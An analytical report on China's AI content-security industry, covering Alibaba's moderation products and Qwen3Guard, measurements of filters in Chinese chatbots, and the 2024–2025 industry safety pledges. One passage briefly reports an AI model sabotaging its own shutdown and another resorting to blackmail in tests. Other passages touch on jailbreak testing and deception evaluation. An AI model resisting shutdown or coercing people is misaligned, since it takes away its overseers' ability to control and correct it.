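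In the console, customers can turn off labels they don't need, such as those for superstition or advertising, and add their own keywords. For images, they can also change the scores that count as medium or high risk. Changes take effect within two to five minutes.

Some "red-line" labels stay on for both text and images. Alibaba doesn't list them in either set of instructions, but they probably include the most serious political categories. Its instructions for the separate text-moderation service list no such exception. The difference may reflect Alibaba's legal position. On Model Studio, it supplies a model to the public through an API, which makes it a provider under the Interim Measures. When it sells a separate filter, it only assesses text from another company's model.

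Customers who don't buy the extra service still have some protection. In its Chinese-language instructions, Alibaba Cloud describes the models' own compliance checks as generally effective and the paid service as an additional layer.

### What the checks cost

The table shows the estimated cost of some of these services for a chatbot that makes two million text checks a day, or 60 million in a 30-day month. The mainland prices come from Alibaba's product documentation and the international ones from Alibaba Cloud's *Activation and billing overview* (2026). The estimates ignore discounts and assume each text fits into one call.

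| Service | Price per 10,000 calls | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Basic text moderation, mainland | from CNY 7.50 | from CNY 45,000 |
| Moderation of AI-generated text by a language model, mainland | CNY 20 | CNY 120,000 |
| Guardrails content check, international | US$6 | US$36,000 |
| Guardrails with all three main checks, international | US$18 | US$108,000 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, international | US$8 | US$48,000 |

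Alibaba Cloud charges about half as much for checks by a language model on the mainland as it does for the Guardrails content check internationally. Each mainland call can contain at most 2,000 characters, so a 5,000-character reply needs three calls. Model Studio charges by the token (a word or part of a word) and bills every check for at least 1,000 tokens, so short messages cost more per token. Its image checks cost CNY 15 per 10,000 calls.

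Customers can also pay for a dedicated copy of the Guardrails models on computers that no other customer uses. Alibaba Cloud's *Overview of billing for dedicated instances* warns that these copies don't receive the updates made to the general version. The customer's own staff would therefore have to add newly sensitive phrases to its keyword list.

### Turning labelling work into a product

Chinese rules require companies to label AI-generated content, including content that users upload to a platform. Alibaba had to label such content on its own services and now sells the resulting tools. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for detecting and labeling AIGC* describes a system that detects AI-generated content, adds digital watermarks and checks that the result complies with the rules. Alibaba refined the system in Qwen and other products.

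Social networks can use Alibaba's detector to check pictures that users upload, such as a realistic image of a flood. The detector estimates whether AI made the picture and looks for a hidden identifier in the file. If it finds one, it returns the information stored there, and the network can label the picture before publishing it. An "Ultra" version also looks for real photographs partly altered with AI. Other detectors handle text, voices and video.

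According to Alibaba, TC260 recognised the system as a practice case for GB 45438-2025, the mandatory labelling standard. This helps Alibaba sell the system, because customers can point to a method the standards committee has endorsed. The endorsement doesn't show how often the detectors are wrong, and Alibaba's description gives no error rates. A surviving hidden identifier is fairly strong evidence, but if someone has removed it, the detector has to rely on less certain clues.

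Alibaba's staff would have had to do much of this work even if no other company had paid for it. Selling the system spreads the cost of engineers and lawyers over many customers, and a small platform can comply without employing image forensics specialists.

### Alibaba's arguments in 2024

Alibaba also tried to influence where developers would have to control content. In *Exploration & Practice on Generative AI Governance* (February 2024), Deng described Alibaba's approach as a set of controls on training, launch, generation and the later spread of content. In a white paper published that month and quoted by Bit Wise, Alibaba attributed much of the content risk to malicious prompts and called control of users one of the most effective measures.

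An Alibaba article in April proposed three limits on training data: national security, personal information and companies' trade secrets. Within those limits, it called for regulators to be more open about what developers could use. It suggested dealing with the remaining risks by restricting outputs and providing remedies after harm occurred.

There were good technical reasons for this position, since output filters are quicker to change than a trained model, and a model needs some exposure to harmful material to recognise it. But Alibaba also had commercial reasons to favour it. Looser rules would have given Qwen more training data, and greater reliance on output controls would have increased demand for the filters Alibaba Cloud sells.

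Regulators rejected Alibaba's proposal to combine stricter tests of model outputs with lighter controls on training data. The final national standard, published in April 2025 with Alibaba Cloud among its drafters, kept the requirement to filter all training data. It also expanded the manual check from 4,000 items overall to 4,000 for each type of data, and made the 90% pass mark for a model's answers a firm requirement. Some developers may still follow Alibaba's advice, because officials can test a model's answers much more easily than they can inspect its training data.

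### How Qwen3Guard works

In 2025 the Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers that anyone can download under an open licence. Alibaba Cloud recommends checks built on Qwen3Guard for Model Studio. The classifiers come in three sizes, the largest with eight billion parameters, and support 119 languages and dialects. One version classifies a whole prompt or response, while the other checks a response as the model generates it.

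Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, sort harmful content into nine categories:

- violence
- non-violent illegal acts
- sexual content
- personal information
- suicide and self-harm
- unethical acts
- politically sensitive topics
- copyright violations
- jailbreaks, which apply only to users' prompts

Each text is labelled safe, unsafe or "controversial". The controversial label covers cases that depend on context or on the customer's policy. The customer treats these texts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

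The team trained the main version on more than 1.19 million examples, about 27% of them in Chinese and 22% in English. Some came from human annotators and others from language models. The team paired dangerous questions with harmless ones of similar wording, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the classifier wouldn't treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. Models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the team generated those answers with a model that had no such training. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, with a small set of human judgements as a reference.

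To find controversial examples, the researchers split the data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, one stricter and one more lenient. They used each pair to classify the other half and marked an example as controversial when the two classifiers gave it different labels. This meant human annotators didn't have to decide every borderline case.

On seven English tests of detecting harmful prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 90.0 out of 100. The best older classifier averaged 87.0. The comparison favours Qwen3Guard because the researchers counted the better of its two modes' scores on each test.

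The Chinese results include an in-house test of politically sensitive content, with 1,412 prompts and 4,038 responses. The table gives the F1 scores for prompts.

| Classifier | ToxicChat | WildGuard test | Political test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.0 | 88.0 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 78.7 | 84.8 | 72.3 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 69.7 | 87.2 | 48.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 46.6 | 70.3 | 19.8 |

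Qwen3Guard beats PolyGuard by almost 17 points on average when its better mode is used for each test. Without the political test, the lead falls to about five points. The other classifiers' developers didn't train them to apply Alibaba's political policy, so their low scores on the political test are weak evidence of how well they detect other kinds of harm. But those scores show why a developer in China couldn't simply install Meta's Llama Guard and expect it to satisfy the CAC.

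The choice of mode also matters most for politics. Switching from strict to loose lowers Qwen3Guard's score by 16 points on the political prompts but by only three on the WildGuard prompts. Qwen3Guard must therefore have put many of the political prompts that the team considered harmful in the controversial category. A mainland chatbot would probably need strict mode, even though it scores lower on ToxicChat.

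The version that checks text as it appears raises an alarm when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. A chatbot can use such a tool to stop an answer partway through. In a test on 813 responses, about 86% of first alarms came in the sentence that human annotators had chosen. The classifier did worse when the text included a model's reasoning as well as its answer, detecting the problem within 128 tokens about two thirds of the time.

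### Using the classifier for training

Zhao and colleagues also used Qwen3Guard to train a small Qwen model, at first rewarding it only for responses that the classifier labeled safe. With its reasoning mode off, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% on a test made up mostly of harmful prompts. An outside classifier, WildGuard, rated all of its responses safe. However, a chatbot that refused so readily could easily fail the national standard's test of questions it must answer.

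The researchers then added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusals. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, while WildGuard still rated 98.1% of the responses safe. A large Qwen model that also acted as a judge rated only 86.5% safe. The experiment shows how a classifier can take over some of the annotators' grading. A developer who trains with Qwen3Guard also builds Alibaba's judgements into its own model.

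### Politics, weapons and the model's own behaviour

In the Qwen3Guard technical report, Zhao and colleagues define political content as deliberately spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. An accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen killings would be acceptable under that definition. Alibaba Cloud's commercial labels are broader and can apply to any text about the current leader. The report doesn't explain which approach the annotators of the political test followed, so a high score could mean that Qwen3Guard is good at recognising falsehoods or at recognising forbidden subjects.

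Dangerous knowledge falls into several categories that also cover much milder material. Instructions for making a weapon count as violence, as do depictions of violence. Hacking is grouped with theft and drug production under non-violent illegal acts. Since there is no level above "unsafe", advice on shoplifting and a working plan to attack a power grid could receive the same labels. Those labels are enough to block an answer in either case, but a team that wanted to investigate the most dangerous requests first would need another way to find them.

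Alibaba's staff knew about at least some of these larger risks. Alibaba Cloud wrote the *Foundation Model Safety Research Report* (2024) with the state research institute CAICT and some thirty other organisations. The report lists cyberattacks that ordinary people can carry out among the new dangers of large models. A classifier can block a request for attack code, but like Yidun's filters, it doesn't measure the underlying model's capabilities.

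None of Qwen3Guard's nine categories specifically concerns the model's own behaviour, such as deceiving its developers or copying itself to another computer. The jailbreak category covers what a user is trying to do. The classifier also labels whether a response is a refusal, which is useful for the refusal tests in the national standard but has little to do with loss of control.

Qwen3Guard can also check a model's reasoning. If a model wrote out a plan to mislead its developers, Qwen3Guard might label the plan unethical, because that category is very broad. But the researchers looked for the same harms in reasoning as in answers, and they didn't report testing Qwen3Guard on models that were trying to deceive anyone.

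By 2026 Qwen3Guard had newer competitors. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on another safety classifier, cites YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 model designed to reason about its decisions and adapt to different policies. Alibaba Cloud was still selling safety checks that used Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B in March 2026.

### Selling checks to competitors

A developer that uses Alibaba's filters sends a competitor its users' prompts and its model's responses, which could reveal how many people use its chatbot, what they want from it and where the model fails. A contract can restrict what Alibaba does with the data, but the developer would struggle to verify that Alibaba complies. The developer also depends on a rival for a service it needs to keep its chatbot online.

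Qwen3Guard's open licence reduces this problem. A competitor can run the classifier on its own computers without sending Alibaba anything or paying for each call. It would need its own engineers to operate it and staff to keep up with new sensitive phrases, so the free option suits a company with an established compliance team better than a start-up.

Alibaba has to get its own models through the CAC's tests, so customers also benefit from practical experience that a pure software vendor lacks. It uses related tools on its own platform, which gives it a strong reason to fix weaknesses quickly. But customers have to check what they are buying. Alibaba Cloud's *What compliance requirements can AI security guardrails help you meet?* (2026) still matched the product to TC260-003 five months after the national standard took effect.

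Alibaba's classifier, Qwen3Guard, may be a better check on a competitor's model than on Qwen. The team built it from Qwen models and used other Qwen models to label its training data, so the classifier and the chatbot may miss some of the same problems. Alibaba could make the check on Qwen more independent by adding a classifier from another developer, as Zhao and colleagues did when they used WildGuard to evaluate their training experiment.

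## What the filters do in five Chinese chatbots

Vendors' documentation describes what a filter is supposed to catch, but finding out what happens in a live service requires asking a chatbot the same sensitive questions many times and recording the results. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues for a network-security conference in February 2026, reports such tests of Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen.

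The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to compile 80 potentially sensitive questions. They wrote each one in English, Simplified Chinese (used on the mainland) and Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong), making 240 versions. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, a program entered every version into each service five times with web search on, for a total of 1,200 conversations per service. It opened a new chat each time so that earlier questions couldn't affect the result.

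### Telling a filter from a refusal

A user who reads "Sorry, I can't answer that" can't tell whether the model wrote it or a filter outside the model supplied it. In the first case, the annotators' work stopped the answer, and in the second, the work of the team or vendor behind the filter did.

Ablove and colleagues distinguished input blocks, search blocks, output blocks and model refusals by comparing the text on the page with the status messages each service sent to their browser. An input block came before any search or answer. A search block came after the service had started looking for web pages but before it wrote anything. In an output block, the service began to answer and then stopped, usually replacing the text with an error message. When the model itself refused, the refusal arrived as a normal, complete answer with no sign of a block.

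DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen labelled their blocks with error codes. Doubao and Baidu-Chat often didn't, so the researchers relied on other signs, such as a pop-up suggesting a new topic. Some Baidu-Chat answers broke off after a word or two. The researchers ruled out a slow browser as the cause because this kept happening with the same questions. The counts for Doubao and Baidu-Chat depend more on interpretation than those for the other three.

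Refusals by the models were much rarer than blocks. The paper lists 57, of which 36 came from DeepSeek. Questions that drew a refusal did so in only three of five runs on average. Training also affected some answers that no filter stopped. When asked in Simplified Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang had lost his post, Qwen described a normal rotation of officials in one run and cited reports of an extramarital affair in the other four. The researchers concluded that training alone was too unreliable to satisfy strict legal controls.

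### How often each service blocked

The table shows how many questions each service blocked at least once in five runs and what share of its blocks came at the output stage.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified (of 80) | Traditional (of 80) | Total (of 240) | Share of blocks at output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | 79% |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | 53% |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | 62% |
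| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 11% |

Baidu-Chat blocked 504 of its 1,200 conversations, Kimi blocked 384 and DeepSeek blocked 230. DeepSeek made 143 of its blocks at output, which matches the 62% share the paper reports, although one sentence in the paper calls them input blocks. Qwen blocked 165 times at input, about three quarters of its total, while Baidu-Chat blocked only once at input.

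Some blocks came during the search stage. Kimi stopped 121 times after finding web pages, and Baidu-Chat stopped 38 times before returning any results and 69 times afterwards. Search creates a problem that clean training data can't solve, because the service brings in new text after the user asks a question. The sites the services returned most often included seven that mainland users can't reach, including Wikipedia and the *New York Times*.

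A chatbot with a low block count may still be restricted in what it says. ByteDance, for example, may have trained Doubao to give acceptable answers, which would leave its filter little to block. The counts also don't indicate the size of a company's compliance team, since one short list of common names can cause hundreds of blocks.

The percentages are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions they expected the services to block. They tested for one week, from the United States, on versions the companies have since replaced, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Max. Earlier checks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan showed similarly consistent input blocking, but the researchers didn't test from mainland China. In the slides for their talk, Ablove and colleagues noted that the services kept changing during the study. The tests took place eight months before the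 national standard came into force.

### Consistent at input, erratic at output

When DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi or Qwen blocked a question at input, it did so in all five runs. Output blocking was far less consistent. Counted separately for each service, 349 questions triggered an output block at least once, and only 29 did so every time.

The input filters appear to use fixed keyword lists. Ablove and colleagues found that every question blocked at input contained a term or combination of terms that was enough by itself to trigger the block. The filters' consistency alone is weak evidence for keyword lists, because a classification model also normally gives the same text the same label.

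The differences between languages also suggest that the filters rely on lists compiled by people. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English. Qwen, for example, blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered those two in Chinese. A classifier that judged meaning should treat a question and its translation alike, whereas lists that people compile separately for each language can easily differ.

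Four of the services, all except Baidu-Chat, blocked the input "What does 'May 35th' mean?" in both simplified and traditional Chinese. The phrase is code for 4 June, the date of the 1989 crackdown. Somebody who knew the code probably added it to a list, and the standard's weekly keyword updates depend on that kind of knowledge.

The type of output filter is harder to identify. The irregular results could come from a classification model that scores each answer, or from a plain word list, since a chatbot words its answer differently each time. DeepSeek blocked its answers to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four out of five runs in every language, and nearly any correct answer contains Xi Jinping's name. The standard requires a model to answer questions about China's political system, but a filter outside the model can still block them in the live service.

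If these inferences are right, the two kinds of filter need different maintenance. Staff can test an input list by submitting each question once. An output filter needs repeated tests because the same question may get a different result next time. Kimi's output filter blocked answers to 82 questions a total of 203 times, so asking each question once would have triggered a block only about half the time. The paper doesn't establish whether the unblocked answers were harmless or the filter missed them.

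### Who built the filters

Ablove and colleagues don't identify who built any of the filters, but they found that DeepSeek and Kimi sent usage data to a performance-monitoring product from ByteDance's Volcengine. Both developers were therefore willing to use a competitor's tools, though this one isn't a content filter. The evidence is stronger for Qwen, whose warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content" closely matches the error message on Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio. The chatbot therefore probably uses Alibaba's own checks.

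DeepSeek describes part of its filter in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Software compares each user's question with a keyword list. If it finds a match, it sends the question and the answer, along with 11 written rules, to another DeepSeek model, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. This would explain why some answers appear and then vanish, but not why DeepSeek blocks some questions as soon as they are entered. Those blocks presumably come from a separate check.

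One of the 11 rules requires answers to comply with local policies and laws. Another prohibits help with weapons, controlled biochemicals and hacking. The same filter therefore does content-security work and covers some requests that could contribute to a catastrophe. But like Qwen3Guard's categories, its rules don't separate minor crimes from major attacks.

DeepSeek tested the filter on 1,120 questions of its own, half in Chinese and half in English, with an OpenAI model as the judge.

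| DeepSeek-R1 | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, no filter | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary questions, with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| Jailbreak prompts, no filter | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| Jailbreak prompts, with filter | 4.3% | 87.3% |

The filter, rather than the model's training, provided almost all of the protection against jailbreaks. The test questions covered DeepSeek's four categories: discrimination, crime, personal harm and ethics. These don't include politics, the subject of most outside research on DeepSeek's filters.

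### The same model on two hosts

Another way to separate the effects of filters from those of training is to run the same model on two companies' servers. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), an ASPI report with funding from the Human Rights Foundation, did this with images. The 200 images included 160 on 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen killings, Falun Gong and Communist Party leaders, plus control groups. The researchers asked each model to describe an image and explain its likely context, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and ran every test three times.

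Through Alibaba Cloud's international service, Qwen3 VL responded to fewer than 30% of the prompts with sensitive images. Error messages indicated that filters had stopped either the input or the output. On an American company's servers, the response rate was 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese and 65% in Traditional Chinese. Nearly all the failures there were refusals written by the model, which suggests that its training caused them.

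Zhipu's GLM-4.5V behaved similarly. On Zhipu's service it gave no response to images of party leaders or Uyghur protests, while on an American host it answered almost everything. The comparison is imperfect because hosts can configure a model differently, but a gap this large is hard to explain without a filter on Zhipu's side.

Alibaba's filter also blocked some harmless material. Qwen responded to only 85% of the control prompts, which mainly showed protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches and a farmers' protest in India. On the American host, it responded to all of them. Alibaba may have chosen to block some harmless protest pictures rather than risk missing a sensitive one.

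The Chinese models sometimes gave incomplete answers instead of refusing. They tended to leave out words such as "crackdown" when shown pictures connected with Tiananmen, and Qwen, GLM and Baidu's Ernie were more likely to write about order and unity. Ryan and colleagues concluded that developers control content in several layers, so a test that counts only refusals will miss part of the control.

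With newer models, too, the host refuses questions that the model itself answers. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested twenty models on questions about companies' annual reports. Moonshot's own API refused 20 of the questions for Kimi K2.6, but the model answered all 20 when the same requests went through an intermediary. Eight of the 20 were about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi, and six were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive.

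Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Moutai, which suggests one filter in front of all three. The error message was "Content Exists Risk", which *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) had recorded in an audit of DeepSeek's API in early 2025. Refusals were rare in this ordinary business material, with Spörer counting 18 in 23,736 attempts with Chinese models, excluding the 20 from Moonshot's API.

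### What travels with downloaded weights

DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that locally run copies of its models lack its filter, and advises other developers to build a similar one. The keyword updates, classifiers and staff who monitor the live service therefore protect only the product the developer hosts.

The effects of training stay with a model when others run it. *R1dacted* (2025) looked for subjects that DeepSeek-R1 refused and most other models didn't, and it found such refusals in locally run copies, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured slant instead of refusals in Kimi K2 Thinking, whose weights Moonshot had published. It found that the model's answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English.

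The effects of training can persist or weaken when other developers build on a model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1's restrictions carry over to models trained on its answers. However, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a derived model that acknowledged the Uyghur detention camps after the DeepSeek original had denied the evidence for them.

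Safety test results also depend on which version the tester uses. CAISI ran downloaded weights on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and warned that Zhipu's API might give different results, especially on safeguards. Such a test leaves out the filters the developer runs on its own service, but it shows what someone who downloads the model gets.

For political content, a filter on the developer's servers meets most of the legal need, because the Interim Measures don't cover a foreign user's private copy. But that filter can't stop an attacker from running the weights elsewhere to help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the harm can occur in any country. A Chinese developer could have an excellent content-security team and a well-filtered chatbot and still publish a model whose only protection against such misuse is its training.

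## The December 2024 safety pledge and what it asks of company teams

Seventeen Chinese companies promised on 24 December 2024 to take appropriate safety measures when they release open models, whose weights anyone can download. The promise is one line in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), a voluntary pledge in six parts. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed. ByteDance signed through its cloud division, Volcengine, so it is unclear whether the pledge covers its model division, Seed. Moonshot was not among the first signatories.

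The alliance, usually called AIIA, works closely with CAICT, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, which follows Chinese work on AI safety, called the pledge the strongest collective position Chinese industry had taken on the subject. It added that nobody can enforce the pledge.

### Six commitments and the staff they need

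The first commitment, on organisation, requires each company to name a leader for AI anquan, set up specialist teams to assess risks, choose its own "risk baselines" (minimum safety standards), and manage risks throughout a model's development and use. The text sets no team size, qualifications or budget. A developer that already has a compliance team could meet most of the wording by giving the team's head the extra title.

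The first commitment also includes the line about open models, which is harder for a compliance team to meet because the published weights don't include the team's filters. The developer has to build the protection into the model's training or decide not to publish the weights, and engineers and senior managers make those choices.

The second commitment requires specialists to red-team each model (deliberately try to make it misbehave) before its release or update. Compliance staff already write test questions, and some will know the usual jailbreaks. But the text gives priority to reasoning and decision-making, and to how large models perform in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A content reviewer can judge an answer about a former leader but probably can't tell whether a model has recommended a dangerous dose of a drug, so the company would need doctors or pharmacists. The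 commitment doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or models that deceive their developers, so the company wouldn't need a virologist to meet it.

The third and fourth commitments cover data and infrastructure. Companies must detect data poisoning (corrupted material planted in the training data), encrypt business data, restrict access to it, and hire or train people to find weaknesses in company systems by attacking them. This is work for data engineers and network-security staff. iFlytek, one of the signatories, audits the code of its training platform and tests its interfaces for unauthorised access, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on how industry handles AI risk. Tencent built a tool that checks AI software components for known vulnerabilities. This work also helps with frontier risk indirectly, because good security makes a powerful model harder to steal.

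The fifth commitment, on transparency, suits a compliance team better. It commits companies to telling the public how they govern safety and what their models' abilities, weaknesses and risks are. Companies can do this in service agreements, which compliance staff already prepare for the filing. Researchers still have to measure a model's abilities before a company can describe them accurately, and the pledge doesn't require companies to publish test results.

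Only the sixth commitment comes close to addressing loss of control. Companies promise to study new uses of AI, such as agents and AI-controlled robots, for "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements". Studying uncontrollable elements requires researchers who can build an agent, put it in unusual situations and work out why it ignored an instruction. But "frontier" in this clause refers to new fields of application, and a company could satisfy it by studying whether a delivery robot treats some customers worse than others. The clause also doesn't specify what a company should do if it finds something alarming.

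### What Zhipu had already promised in Seoul

Seven months earlier, Zhipu had signed an international pledge, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. According to Singer's Carnegie Endowment article, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), the organisers had approached others before the summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), so three companies have signed both pledges.

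The two texts overlap on organisation, red-teaming and transparency, but they differ on what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese pledge, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Accountable governance structures | A named leader and specialist teams |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for severe risks, with planned responses | Baselines that each company chooses |
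| When to stop | No development or deployment if the company can't reduce the risks enough | No such promise |
| Publication | A safety framework that explains how the company assesses risks and when it might withhold a model | Governance measures, and the model's abilities, limits and risks |
| Open models | No specific line | Appropriate safety measures |

A threshold creates jobs that a baseline may not. Suppose a developer sets a threshold by deciding not to release any model that would help an untrained person produce a dangerous virus. Biologists have to design an experiment that measures how much the model helps, engineers have to run it before launch, and somebody needs the authority to cancel the launch. Under the Chinese pledge, the same developer could choose as its baseline a 95% refusal rate on forbidden questions, a rate its compliance team already measures for the CAC.

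Singer suggests that the drafters left out red lines because the government wants AI to strengthen the economy and doesn't want to appear to be overregulating technology companies again. That is plausible, though the pledge gives no reason. CAICT did point companies towards thresholds after they signed. Concordia AI reported that CAICT asked them for details of their safety teams and test sets by 15 March 2025, and encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods. CAICT cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both of which tie safeguards to what a model can do.

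### The July 2025 renewal

CAICT presented a new version of the pledge, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

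The first five commitments barely changed. In the sixth, developers now promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios". A seventh covers international cooperation, public education and skills training.

The drafters also removed the sentence about agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements", though most accounts of the renewal emphasise these additions. A safety team working from the new text would therefore have more reason to study malicious users and less to study whether an agent might escape its owner's control. The text doesn't explain the deletion. It also doesn't define a high-risk scenario, which could mean a fake video of a bank's chief executive or help with a nerve agent.

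AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), which Singer wrote with two colleagues, describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from this second round. That absence is hard to interpret because the text CAICT published doesn't list any companies. It attributes the framework's launch to the network's members, and the founding members were research institutions. DeepSeek's name is still on the 2024 pledge, and its absence a few months later is weak evidence that it had changed its mind about safety.

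### Convergence or political control

A month after the first pledge, Singer wrote that there was a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers. He noted that some sentences in the Chinese and Seoul texts are nearly identical, and argued that the Chinese drafters had probably modeled their text on Seoul's. He also thought the pledge might foreshadow regulation. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups drew up recommendations and a pledge that later fed into China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

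China Media Project disputed that reading and presented the pledge as an example of "imagined convergence". Its researcher, Alex Colville, argued that the signatories understood anquan in the sense used in the national standard, which puts political security first. Ten of the 17 companies had contributed to the standard, and a draft had been public for months when they signed. To show what the standard means in practice, he cited sample questions partly written by one of the main bodies behind it. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

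Colville also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and praised the government's efforts instead, while Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, including official ones.

The wording of the pledge doesn't fit either reading very well. Singer describes the red-teaming in both documents as a search for severe threats, but the Chinese clause mentions no such threats and directs testers to subjects like education and finance. His case is stronger on structure, because Western developers in Seoul also promised a named leader, tests before release and public disclosure. He did note, however, that the Chinese text has no red lines.

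Colville's evidence concerns the standard and the chatbots more than the pledge. The pledge doesn't mention socialist values, prohibited content or the CAC, and penetration tests have little to do with censorship. He also treats the standard's bank of 2,000 questions as red-teaming, although the standard doesn't require those questions to trick the model. His argument is more convincing as a prediction about staffing. A company that already has people testing its model's political answers could report their work under the first two commitments, and nothing in the pledge rules that out.

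CAICT's January 2026 report is better evidence of what the pledge's sponsors intended. In its advice on setting risk limits, the report uses Alibaba as its example of a compliance baseline and OpenAI as its example for frontier risk. Alibaba checks personal information, content security, model security and intellectual property. The report describes AIIA's own benchmark under content security, and cites Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the American evaluator METR for tests of dangerous capabilities. AIIA did add a "frontier" category to its benchmark in 2025.

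CAICT's researchers follow Western work on loss of control. They describe an OpenAI model that sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, and an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail in a test. They also recommend tests for deception, but every example they give comes from a Western company or research group. Their priorities for the short and medium term are tracing AI-generated content, making decisions explainable, improving companies' management and building tests for particular industries. They place AI that exceeds human intelligence in the distant future.

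The pledge's sponsors mostly asked for ordinary corporate risk management, so neither censorship nor preventing catastrophes was their main aim. They left each company to decide how far its risk management should cover political or catastrophic risks.

### What the signatories have disclosed

By January 2026 the pledge had 22 signatories. Eighteen companies had described how they were carrying it out by July 2025, and CAICT counted 43 typical practices, including team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. If every company had described one practice for each of the six commitments, there would have been 108. The 43 may be a selection, so the gap doesn't prove that companies ignored some commitments.

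CAICT reports that Tencent and Alibaba have set up bodies to govern AI anquan, but doesn't give their staff numbers. It describes a common weakness in large companies, where one business department is usually responsible for AI anquan but has to coordinate researchers, lawyers and computing staff who don't report to it. A company could meet the first commitment by naming a leader in such a department, even if that person couldn't delay a release.

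MiniMax promised a specialist AI safety team when it signed the December 2024 pledge, but its annual report for 2025 doesn't describe one. The company may have such a team and not think it worth mentioning to investors.

Nobody seems to check the disclosures systematically, though CAICT suggested that outside partners and supervised trials could verify them in future. Its own list of signatories' practices therefore relies on what companies say about their work and can't show how well they do it.

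The Seoul commitments were more demanding, and fewer companies have kept them. In October 2025, AI Frontiers judged that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them and that compliance was patchy worldwide. That December, the *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades developers, similarly found major gaps in risk disclosure and safety frameworks at Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, but also at the American companies xAI and Meta. Zhipu had told the institute that it was developing a plan for existential risk.

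A company's failure to answer a survey is a poor guide to its safety work. *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) reports that Zhipu, OpenAI and xAI answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in July 2025, while DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported more concrete developments in the autumn of 2026: a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September and a new safety department at ByteDance in October.

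### Whether any rule requires frontier-risk staff

None of the main AI laws, rules and guidance documents China has issued since the pledge legally requires developers to employ people to work on frontier risk.

China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025. Under the new Article 20, the state will support AI research, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and oversight. The article is in a chapter on what the government does to promote cybersecurity, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concluded that the article creates no new binding duties for developers.

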